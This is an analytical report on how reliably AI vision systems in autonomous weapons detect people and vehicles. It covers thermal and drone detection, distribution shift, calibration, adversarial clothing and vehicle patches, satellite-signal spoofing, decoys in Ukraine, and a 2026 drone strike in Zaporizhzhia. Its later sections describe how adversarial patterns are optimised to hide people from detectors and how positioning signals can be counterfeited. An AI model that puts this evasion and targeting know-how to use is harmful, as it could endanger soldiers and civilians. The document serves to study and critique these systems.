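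A small change in a drone's height can affect how well software recognises the same person again. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), a program matched people filmed from a drone to the same people filmed from the ground. Its first choice was right 36 percent of the time with the drone at 10 metres and 16 percent at 15 metres. A drone that passed a target to a ground robot would need this kind of matching.

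Motion blur comes from movement while the camera is collecting light. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, a drone flying sideways at 20 metres a second moves 20 centimetres, which smears a person 100 metres away by almost four pixels. Turning at 50 degrees a second causes more blur, because the drone rotates half a degree during the exposure and smears everything by 16 pixels, nearly twice the person's width. Common thermal sensors also leave a trail behind moving objects, because each pixel takes time to warm and cool.

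Crowds are difficult partly because many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object and keep only the one with the highest score. If two people stand shoulder to shoulder, this step can delete one of them. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) tested a detector small enough for a drone on VisDrone pictures, including crowded squares. It reports a precision of 57 percent and a recall of 41 percent, which means that 43 of every 100 detections were wrong and the detector missed 59 of every 100 people. The paper nevertheless describes the system as highly reliable when it flags something, which is hard to reconcile with that precision.

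### Finding people from a drone

*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studies drones that search for missing hikers. An autonomous weapon would have to solve the same problem of detecting people before it could assess what they were doing.

A pilot used a camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide to film a person walking along a trail. Venkat and Anjali counted the walker as covered in a frame if the walker was among the software's 16 strongest detections. At 117 metres, a standard detector called YOLO11n covered the walker, who wore red on pale gravel, in 92 percent of frames when the software cut each frame into 24 tiles and examined every tile at full resolution. Coverage fell to 2 percent when the software instead shrank the whole frame to the detector's normal input size. The camera had recorded enough detail in both cases, but using that detail took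 24 times as much computing, which is a heavy load for a small drone.

On another day, a camera at heights between 60 and 117 metres recorded a person in ordinary clothes who lay in the open, sat by a tree or lay half under branches. The best version of YOLO11n detected this person in 0 to 7.5 percent of samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, it detected them in up to 100 percent of samples at 90 metres and 95 percent at 60 metres.

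The experiment was small, with one site and one or two people, and it changed height, pose, clothing and cover at the same time. Its result is still worrying for autonomous weapons, because soldiers wear earth colours and badly wounded people often lie still. A weapon that fails to detect a wounded person will not aim at them, but it will also not account for them when it attacks a truck beside them.

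No single setting worked at every height. The tiling that did best at 117 metres covered the walker in only 4 percent of frames at nine metres. A version trained on everyday photographs covered the walker in 88 percent of frames at nine metres but in no more than 18 percent at 60 metres or above. A drone diving at a target passes through all these heights within seconds.

Venkat and Anjali describe a real search for a missing person in which a detector also performed much worse than on its benchmark. It had 84 percent recall and 79 percent precision on mountain-rescue pictures, but in 18,759 frames from the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

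Another method, airborne optical sectioning, worked much better. A drone takes many thermal pictures along a path and combines them so that the leaves blur away and the ground stays sharp. In 17 field experiments, it found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. But the people had to keep still, and the drone flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of about one metre a second, slower than most crews would fly over enemy soldiers.

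Research on camouflage relies largely on animals. *CAMotion* (2026) describes the standard collections. The makers of one gathered its 76 pictures by searching Google for "camouflaged animal". Another includes people along with more than 90 animal species. A high score for finding camouflaged animals is weak evidence that a system can find hidden soldiers.

Tests in which every picture contains a hidden object are also flawed because software can do well on them without learning to recognize when nothing is hidden. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) presents 16,245 images, including 3,050 with no object and 4,195 with objects in plain view. Marking anything in either group as hidden is a false positive. The same mistake could cause a weapon to fire into a hedge with a civilian behind it.

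### Thermal images and combined sensors

Night and thermal crossover affect every thermal camera, and Lenhard and colleagues found that the background mattered about as much. Their detector missed 12 percent of drones over water and 22 percent against the sky, but 64 percent in front of buildings and 68 percent in other urban scenes. Scenes with buildings made up 43 percent of the training frames, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the misses there. The detector also missed 71 percent of the drones that appeared small in the image, with bounding boxes of less than 64 square pixels.

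The obvious response is to combine sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Software can merge the raw images before detection, or run a separate detector on each and compare the results. Merging before detection lets a network use a faint warm patch and a faint outline together, but the two cameras must be closely aligned. At 100 metres, a half-degree misalignment between two cameras like the one above shifts the thermal image by 16 pixels, so a person's heat appears beside their outline.

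Comparing results afterwards avoids most of that difficulty but requires a rule for disagreements. Suppose a colour camera and a thermal camera each detect 60 percent of the people in a scene, and their misses are independent. A system that accepts a detection from either camera detects 84 percent, but it also has the false alarms of both. A system that requires a detection from both cameras has far fewer false alarms but detects only 36 percent. An army might accept detections from either camera when deciding where to look and require detections from both before an attack. When checking for bystanders near a target, accepting a detection from either camera is safer even at the last moment, since a false alarm would only stop the attack.

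It is doubtful that the two cameras fail independently, because rain degrades both at once and neither can see a person under a roof. Some published comparisons don't test cameras in combination. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) scored the same detector separately on thermal, greyscale and night-vision versions of a collection of 1,700 drone images. The scores can help a buyer choose one camera, but they don't measure what a second camera would add.

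### When conditions differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it receives in use. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports the best-known military example, U.S. Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of an experimental program that looked for surface-to-surface missiles. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was 90 percent confident.

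The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the story does not show how much the angle mattered, although it is often told as a failure caused by the new angle. Simpson also did not say how many images the test used or how the testers measured accuracy. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test. The story is an anecdote, but later experiments with published data found similar drops in accuracy.

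In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal videos of four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. It reached an average precision (AP) of 99.6 percent on other frames from those distances, but 37.7 percent at 3 kilometres with the same vehicles, desert and camera. At 3 kilometres, AP was 62 percent for tanks and 16 percent for pickup trucks, and 70 percent of its tank detections and 28 percent of its pickup detections were correct. Confusing pickups with tanks is the kind of mistake the principle of distinction is meant to prevent, although some of these errors may have been badly placed boxes.

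The 99.6 percent is also less impressive than it looks. The collection has one video for each vehicle, distance and time of day, filmed at 30 frames a second as the vehicle drove in a circle. The test frames therefore came from the same videos as the training frames and could be nearly identical to them.

Changing only the camera can lower a detector's score. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On pictures from the sharper camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 69 percent and one trained on the other scored 46. The detector trained on the sharper camera showed almost no loss on pictures from the other. Automatic adjustments inside a camera also cause errors. In one recording, the camera changed its contrast between two frames and the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible. On the largest of their test sets, scores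 ranged from 13 to 75 percent when the training data changed, but only from 65 to 76 when the model changed.

A fair test has to keep whole places or recordings out of the training data. Venkat and Anjali compared this kind of test with the published split between training and test images, using thermal images of people. Their own small detector found 33 percent of people with the published split and 12 percent when they held back whole recordings, though other differences between the two tests may account for part of the gap. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in one release of a mountain-rescue collection were exact copies of training images.

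Older military benchmarks such as MSTAR, a long-used set of radar images of vehicles, have a related weakness. The version used in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) has 11 target types, each represented by a single object with a recorded serial number. The training images show each object from a radar angle of 17 degrees, and the test images from 15 degrees. A program can do well by learning the dents and fittings of one particular T-72, and the test doesn't measure how it would handle a second T-72 with boxes strapped to its turret.

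### Confidence scores

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that eight in ten detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers sort detections into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, *n*ᵦ is the number of detections in group *b*, and *N* is the total. If Simpson's program had given every detection a score of 0.9 and been right a quarter of the time, its ECE would have been 0.65. A rule that permits attacks at scores of 0.9 or more would have permitted an attack on every mistaken detection.

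Small targets can instead make a detector underconfident. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) examines thermal drone images in which a person fills on average less than a thousandth of the picture. If a detector places its box two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too low, the IoU is 0.87 for a person whose box measures 32 by 96 pixels, but 0.30 for one whose box measures 4 by 12. The second value is below the usual pass mark of 0.5, although the software has found the person. Training that penalizes confidence in boxes that fail this test then teaches the detector to give low confidence scores to correct detections.

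Zhang and Su found that a standard calibration method based on this pass mark made calibration worse. In the scenes where people stood out least, a version of the calibration error that also accounts for how well boxes fit rose from 0.069 to 0.076. They replaced the pass mark with a measure based on the distance between the boxes and their difference in size, which reduced the error compared with the standard method and barely changed detection accuracy. In another experiment, they moved the same people onto different backgrounds and the detector's confidence changed, so part of its score for a person came from the warm pavement around them.

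Engineers can also correct scores after training by comparing them with results on a set of test pictures, but the correction may not hold elsewhere. Venkat and Anjali chose thresholds at one location to allow one false detection per frame, but at new locations YOLO11n produced up to three per frame. A larger model on the ground, which rechecked the 16 strongest detections, raised recall from 45 to 54 percent but did not reliably reduce false detections. With this check, the system averaged 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute at two frames a second. Many may be repeated detections of the same rock, so an operator might see far fewer separate alarms, but an autonomous weapon could attack on the first false detection.

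### Training on synthetic images

Militaries have few pictures of enemy weapons, and those rarely cover every angle and every kind of weather. Synthetic images are one way to fill the gaps. A designer can render a three-dimensional model of a missile launcher from above in snow and get a perfect label without manual work, because the launcher's position in the scene is already recorded. Such images could have given Simpson's program the overhead views it lacked.

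Results so far are mixed. Safdar and colleagues describe earlier work in which a network generated unseen views of vehicles from a thermal collection. A classifier that used these views reached 68 percent for one type of vehicle at 1,000 metres. They also cite a study in which simulated training images made recognition more robust to changes in size and angle. Liezenga and colleagues consider synthetic images promising but conclude that real military footage is crucial.

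Thermal images are harder to simulate than ordinary ones because the software must work out how warm each surface is after hours of sun, wind or engine use. *ThermalDiffusion* describes software that turns ordinary images into artificial thermal ones. On daytime scenes, a version trained on daytime data matched real thermal images more closely than versions trained on nighttime data or a mixture. Lenhard and colleagues plan to investigate how realistic the simulated heat must be before a detector benefits.

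Synthetic training also shares a weakness with written specifications, since it covers only what somebody thought to include. If no designer puts a farmer with a rifle in the simulated village, the classifier will not encounter one until it is deployed.

Extra training on real pictures can also help much less in simulated snow than on clean pictures. van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of one model on a few hundred military photographs, and its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 56 to 88 percent. Its robustness score for simulated snow, which measures how much of that accuracy remains as the snow thickens, fell from 54 to 36 percent. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. The robustness score therefore fell because accuracy rose much more on clean pictures than in snow. A test on clean pictures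 alone would not have shown how little the model improved in snow.

### What vision-language models add

Large vision-language models give text answers to questions about pictures. They are trained on far more kinds of object than an ordinary detector, so they may be able to name a vehicle they were not trained to find. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) combined a detector with such a model in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*. The detector marked anything that might be a vehicle, and the model then named each marked object. In some pictures, the second step also removed false detections.

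GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified about 74 percent of military vehicles at 1,000 metres and 73 percent at 2,000 when the prompt listed possible answers and included instructions to reason step by step. Between 3,000 and 5,000 metres, its accuracy was 36 percent. In simulated bad weather, it misidentified a tank as a boat, and its output cited the curved hull and surrounding water as signs of a vehicle designed to travel on water. The fluent explanation would make this mistake harder for a hurried operator to catch.

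Those models are several generations old. Later comparisons suggest that better models make fewer such errors, but they mostly give examples rather than error rates. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small commercial models directed simulated defenders against approaching drones, and each mistook at least one civilian drone for a hostile one. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) reports that a stronger model recognised camera drones as civilian and held the defenders back, while a cheaper model sent defenders after them. The images of civilian drones were clear photographs, mostly from stock-picture sites, whereas a drone in the field may appear as a dozen grey pixels.

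*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (Zhan and Yuan, 2026) tested 11 models on drone pictures and found that open models, which anyone can download, did worse than closed ones. Extra training on drone images significantly narrowed the gap. The gap matters because a closed commercial model usually runs in a distant data centre, and jamming can cut a drone off from it. A drone that must work without a link has to carry its model, which probably means a smaller one.

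*MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models can recognise what people intend to do. It contains 5,702 multiple-choice questions about real drone footage, including some about the intentions of people or vehicles. On a tenth of the questions, people got 80 percent right overall and 89 percent right on intentions, where guessing would give 25 percent. Dai and colleagues found that the 16 models they tested had trouble with perception and even more with reasoning about events. People also did poorly on some tasks, scoring only 42 and 29 percent on two kinds of counting question. But the questions about intentions concern scenes such as traffic and emergencies, and a model that can tell that a driver means to turn left may not be able to tell that a man with a radio is directing mortar fire.

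### Weapons, surrender and legal status

Gun-detection software is mainly made for security cameras. *Real Time Deep Learning Weapon Detection Techniques for Mitigating Lone Wolf Attacks* (2024) combined three versions of one detector and found that this had the best recall and average precision. It leaves thermal images and more kinds of weapon to future work. A pistol a few metres from a corridor camera may fill hundreds of pixels. From a drone at 100 metres, it would be about four pixels long, so the corridor results are very little guide to how well the software would work on a drone.

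Protective symbols are easier to recognise because they are designed to stand out. Devitt and colleagues showed a standard detector marking the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. In 2021 they judged that recognising basic signs of surrender, and perhaps people who are hors de combat, would range from easy to difficult but was not impossible. This was an informed opinion, and the demonstration with the crosses doesn't show that a detector can handle the harder cases.

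Hinck and colleagues use drone footage from recent wars to illustrate the problem of recognising people who are surrendering or wounded. The footage was taken just before drones dropped explosives on soldiers, some of them wounded. The pictures show what the software would have to recognise, but are presented without an error rate for any program.

No public benchmark appears to measure how well a sensor system recognises surrender on a battlefield or identifies whether a person is a combatant. Nathan Wood's claim that machines can reliably recognise gestures of surrender therefore lacks a published error rate. A useful test would use footage of people surrendering, waving at the drone, stretching, carrying tools and throwing grenades, at several distances and with some of them behind bushes. It would count how often the software missed a surrender and how often it reported one that wasn't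 there. At 100 metres, an arm ten centimetres thick is about two pixels across, so distance alone would probably make the test hard.

Existing military tests do not measure whether a system can recognise legal status. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and family cars into a single class called "vehicle", because the civilian data for their extra training contained no tanks, and put everyone on foot into a class called "person". A perfect score on that test would not show that a system could tell combatants from civilians, or military vehicles from civilian ones. *SAMChat* (2025) separates military from civilian sites in aerial photographs, using labels from an expert in military imagery. Such an expert can recognise a barracks from its layout, but labelling a stranger in a street would require knowing what the person had been doing.

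Tests of legal reasoning don't measure perception. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) gave 21 commercial language models 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and found critical gaps. Because the questions describe the situation in words, a model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to detect in a video that a soldier had dropped a rifle.

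Armies may have better tests, but outsiders can't check them. Even the footage used by Liezenga and colleagues is available only to members of the European project that filmed it. This secrecy ensured that none of the public models had trained on the footage, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test on newer models or checking which kinds of people and vehicles the footage leaves out.

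## Tests with camouflage, decoys and false signals

Rain and branches hide people by chance, but an opponent can look for a detector's weaknesses and exploit them. If a detector misses one person in ten and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all eight members of a squad is one in 100 million. But if the squad finds one disguise that works, all eight can use it. An error rate measured on people who weren't trying to hide is therefore a very poor guide to how often the detector will miss people who are.

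Eight US Marines evaded an AI detection system with very simple tricks. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

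The story rests on the memory of one DARPA official, Phil Root, who told it to Scharre. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes a book passage with the same details, but that passage comes from the same witness. The trial probably took place around 2019, since DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests of the same programme with Marines in California that year. Scharre warned in 2023 that the result was already out of date. A detector trained on more postures would probably catch a somersaulting Marine today. A Marine hidden by a box is harder to detect, because the box covers the whole person and the software would have to flag a moving box as suspicious.

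### Hiding, imitating and misleading

Hiding a target with a net, a smoke screen or an insulating blanket reduces the signal that reaches the sensor, and it works on human observers as well as on software.

Imitation gives the sensor a strong but misleading signal. A classifier that labels a realistic inflatable tank "tank" is working much as its designers intended, because the image does look like a tank.

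Adversarial patterns are optimised to exploit the detector's neural network. Software changes a pattern slightly, calculates how the detector's score would change, and keeps adjusting the pattern to lower the score across many simulated views. A person can still see a man wearing a shirt printed with the finished pattern, but the detector may not report him. Similar patterns can make a detector report an object that isn't there.

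An opponent can also interfere with the signals a robot uses to measure position and distance. Jamming drowns a satellite-navigation signal in noise, which the receiver can usually detect. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, so the receiver may calculate a false position without detecting a fault. Radar and lidar measure distance by timing echoes, so they can be deceived in similar ways. A false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes an object appear 15 metres too far away, because light travels 30 metres in that time and the distance is counted both out and back.

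Counterfeit satellite signals can give an autonomous weapon a false position, which can be as dangerous as mislabeling an object. If the weapon may attack only inside a set zone, it could treat a village outside the zone as being inside. To detect this, engineers can compare the satellite position with motion sensor data or with landmarks in camera images. Motion sensors don't depend on radio, but their errors grow with time, so a slow enough drift in the counterfeit signal may be hard to notice.

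### Clothing that defeats person detectors

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, made clothes that look ordinary to the eye but show a pattern of cold patches on a thermal camera. Volunteers wearing the clothes turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera. YOLOv9, a widely used detector, missed the volunteers in 80 percent of indoor pictures and 77 percent of outdoor ones, compared with 7 and 8 percent when they wore ordinary clothes. Clothes with the same number of patches in random places caused misses in only 27 and 23 percent, so most of the effect came from how the patches were arranged rather than from the heat they blocked.

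The clothes worked from every side, but their effect depended on posture and distance. When standing volunteers crossed their arms over the pattern, the miss rate fell from 81 to 61 percent. With the wearer facing the camera, the miss rate stayed above 78 percent out to eight metres, then dropped quickly as the pattern became too small in the picture. In weather above about 30 degrees, the patches were nearly as warm as the wearer, which made the pattern faint.

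A drone diving at 80 kilometres an hour covers the last eight metres in about a third of a second and would probably have locked on long before then, so the clothes would be more useful against a ground robot or a fixed gun. However, the limit depends more on the person's width in pixels than on distance. In the 640-pixel camera with a 20-degree view assumed earlier, a person is about 113 pixels wide at eight metres and nine pixels wide at 100 metres. A sharper camera could make the pattern effective from farther away.

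Soldiers also rarely know which detector the enemy uses. Zhu and colleagues found that clothes designed to fool YOLOv9 alone made six other detectors miss the wearer in 19 to 50 percent of pictures. Clothes designed to fool three detectors at once raised this to 57 to 68 percent. All six are related to the three used in the design, so a military detector built differently might be harder to fool.

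Camouflage can fool detectors even when they combine colour and thermal images. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) dressed five volunteers in clothes designed to mislead both kinds of camera and filmed them from 2 to 15 metres away, from all sides, indoors and outdoors. Detectors that merged the two images missed the wearers in 74 to 79 percent of image pairs, compared with 15 to 20 percent for ordinary clothes. In simulation, the clothes had evaded detection almost every time.

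The same experiment tested separate detectors for each camera. The colour detector missed 61 percent of wearers and the thermal detector 64 percent. If those misses were independent, a system that accepted a detection from either camera would miss 39 percent of the wearers, compared with about 1 percent of people in ordinary clothes. The figure for the wearers may well be higher, because the same garment causes both misses.

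### Patterns on vehicles and signs

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe tests with printed patterns on or around real cars, filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The patterns' designers had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In simulation, patterns around the car worked best. In the real pictures from 40 metres, those patterns left the detector with 43 to 75 percent of its normal confidence, while a pattern on the roof left it with only 20 to 34 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern works better outside simulation because it stays aligned with the car as it moves. From 60 metres, the roof pattern left between 21 and 75 percent, depending on the car and the light.

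These figures measure the detector's confidence, not how many cars it missed. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years older than the paper. Woo and Lee tested only this detector.

Woo and Lee also simulated a random pattern on the roof, which cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 percent. An optimised pattern cut it to 6 percent. Nearly three quarters of the loss therefore came from covering the roof with any busy pattern, although they attribute the loss mainly to the optimisation. An army might get much of the benefit from a cheap patterned sheet, without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

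Many other physical tests on vehicles use scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 model car in a pattern that defeated three groups of detectors in 66 to 73 percent of cases, less often than in simulation. It attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *R-PGA* (2026) and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models, on which a car is about 20 centimetres long. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), digital camouflage cut the average precision of unfamiliar detectors by at least 47 percent, but the physical test used a projector instead of painted vehicles. Tests on model cars leave out engine heat, road dust and the effect of viewing a vehicle through 500 metres of haze.

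A patch attack can fail completely at some viewing angles. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each about 300 times. An attack succeeded if a classifier returned the false label the patch was designed to produce.

| Distance | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
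| Under 1 m | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 m | 25% | 20% | no figure |

The 67 percent result is odd and may depend on which objects appeared in that group of pictures. The 0.2 percent result is more informative, because the usual shortcut of pasting a digital patch into a photograph predicted 60 percent success for the same views. The tests used household objects and road signs, so the numbers don't carry over to tanks, but the shortcut could also overestimate how well an attack on a tank would work.

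Attacks that use light instead of print can be even more fragile, and a passing cloud may be enough to make them fail. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes that methods based on shadows, reflections or neon beams often work only in particular lighting and surroundings.

### Decoys and paint in Ukraine

Armies use cruder methods than these. In June 2026, RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* described Russian trucks painted with bold stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find vehicles. The aerospace engineer Todd Humphreys thinks this can work because the trucks no longer resemble the pictures used to train the AI. Engineers would have to retrain it on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the paint. A truck with swirls has already appeared.

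Nobody has published a comparison of how many striped and plain trucks survived. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a person authorises every strike. If so, the paint can still stop the software from pointing out a truck, but a person looking at the picture will recognise it easily.

According to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*, the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 dummy guns and radars by August 2023, and Ukraine's air force chief later said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and dummy Patriot air-defence systems. People may well have picked those targets, so the hits aren't good evidence that decoys fool classifiers.

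Russian forces have also begun placing uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns on pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that the decoys are probably meant to fool drones that identify targets themselves, but that there is no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

Air defence offers the clearest case of a false signal. War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia has sent along with its armed Shaheds since 2024. A reflector gives them a radar echo close enough to a Shahed's that defenders treat them as a threat. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

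Decoys are less economical on the ground. An inflatable armoured vehicle can cost $10,000 or more, and a basic FPV drone about $400, so a decoy destroyed by a drone is a net financial loss for its owner unless it protects something valuable or opens a way through. The article's author, who runs a company that makes decoys and so has a reason to promote them, concedes that their effect on automated classifiers is proposed and has not been observed.

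### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds deceptive pictures to the training set. Against a simulated version of the thermal clothes, it cut the miss rate from 86 to 75 percent, the best result of any defence that Zhu and colleagues tried. They also trained a detector with cold patches placed randomly in one in ten pictures, which cut the miss rate to 77 percent. Raising the share to two in ten lowered average precision on ordinary pictures by more than 10 percent, so a weapon trained that way might be harder to trick but worse at finding people not wearing such clothes.

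Other defences look for parts of a picture that don't resemble ordinary scenes and remove them before detection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on digital pictures. Patches had reduced average precision on people to 31 percent. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent and took 71 milliseconds per picture. A drone at 80 kilometres an hour flies about 1.6 metres in that time. PAD was almost as accurate but took about 30 seconds per picture, in which the same drone would fly about 670 metres.

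PAD's one advantage was that it held up fairly well against attackers who knew about it and designed patches to get past it. SAC, a much faster defence, did not hold up against such attacks. Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were harder for most defences to remove, though they did less damage in the first place.

Zheng and colleagues then photographed 30 printed patches at three, six and nine metres. Most defences that had worked on digital pictures still worked, but PAD did less well because it often misidentified people as patches and erased them. On a weapon, such a defence could erase a bystander from the picture just before an attack.

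Adding sensors forces the opponent to deceive all of them, and radar should be unaffected by a pattern that only shows up as colour or heat. But two cameras are not enough by themselves. In the clothing experiments, clothes designed for both cameras succeeded at least 70 percent of the time against each of eight defences.

Tracking over time gives the detector more chances. If a pattern hides someone in 80 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the detector has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding that person at least once in ten frames. Real frames are far from independent, because the same shirt at the same angle tends to cause the same miss. To avoid false alarms, designers often require several detections before they trust a track. If they require at least five in ten frames, the chance of confirming the hidden person falls to about 3 percent, again assuming independence.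 A higher confidence threshold also makes the person harder to detect, and Zhu and colleagues found that their clothes worked better as the threshold rose.

The weapon also needs a rule for what to do after an anomaly alarm. Holding fire is safer for civilians, but it also protects any soldier with a sticker strange enough to trigger the alarm. If the weapon attacks anyway, the alarm has no effect. A human operator could take a second look if the communications link still works.

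### The danger to civilians

Training a detector to defeat camouflage can make mistaken attacks on civilians more likely. A detector that recognises trucks in any paint has to rely more on their shape, but military and civilian trucks often have the same shape, and colour and markings may be the main visible difference. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian specialist in autonomous systems, told RFE/RL that a system trained on military buses must not extend the category to school buses. If engineers add hundreds of images of striped army trucks to the training set, the detector may start to classify a brightly painted delivery truck as a target.

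Decoys also draw fire to the area around them. The mannequins stand beside roads, and civilians drive on some of the roads where Ukrainian drones hunt for trucks. A drone that attacks a decoy may hit a family driving past. A system trained to attack pickups carrying soldiers and machine guns may also mistake a pickup carrying labourers and pipes for a target.

The law of war allows camouflage and decoys as ruses. It forbids perfidy, which includes killing or wounding an enemy after pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. But the ban can't stop every fighter, and if a machine reliably spares anyone with raised hands, fighters can pretend to surrender to get close to it.

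Designers might respond to faked surrenders by making a robot give less weight to raised hands. Suppose one in 20 people who raise their hands in front of the robot is faking. If the robot ignores raised hands altogether, it will attack 19 people who are really surrendering for every impostor it stops. Some robots could keep their distance and wait, but a drone with four minutes of battery left and no link to its operator can't wait for long or take prisoners.

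## Observations from combat and military use

Researchers running an experiment know what was in front of the camera, while investigators of an attack in war usually have to work it out from wreckage, satellite pictures and what one of the armies tells them. But combat is the only setting where weapons face opponents who are hiding and jamming to stay alive. By 2026, it had also produced at least one fairly well-described case of a drone that seems to have picked its own target and killed people.

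### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* takes these details from a New York Times investigation published on August 24. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

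Meduza's *NYT* summarises the evidence that nobody was flying the drones. They carried video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside drones of this model, the Molniya. This small computer costs from $249 and is usually used in robots and student projects. Ukrainian officials said its data was not encrypted. Specialists could therefore view the terrain images loaded for navigation and read the code, which showed what the software had been trained to recognise and attack. According to Spider's Web's *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), these targets included petrol stations and propane tanks.

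The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but much weaker evidence that software was choosing targets, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. The camera and computer don't prove that it chose targets, since a drone can use both just to stay on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The claim that this drone selected its own target therefore rests mostly on the code, which Ukrainian specialists read and described.

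Reporters checked only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The Insider reports that Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs as Jetson Orins. The wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. The claims about what that drone carried, how it flew and what the code contained come only from Ukrainian officials and experts.

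The accounts also differ on where the code came from. In Meduza's account, officials describe an unencrypted module from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider refers to modules from the wreckage of other drones. It would be a little surprising if a module had survived the fatal explosion in readable condition. Code from another Molniya is still some evidence about the fatal drone, but the two may have run different software, particularly since Ukraine says Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

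### Recognition, navigation and the choice of target

Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that machines are making decisions to strike. In this attack, people had already decided to send the drones to a petrol station and to put propane tanks on the list of things to attack. The software's part was to find a propane tank once the drones arrived.

Nobody has shown whether the drone detected a propane tank. Propane tanks are large, fixed and similar in shape, so they should be much easier to recognise than a soldier in a hedge. But the code shows what the software could look for, but not what it detected that day. When the drone hit the wall, it may have been turning towards a tank it had detected, turning towards something it had mistaken for one, or still following its programmed course. Saved video or a detection log could show which of these happened,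 but the explosion probably destroyed any that existed.

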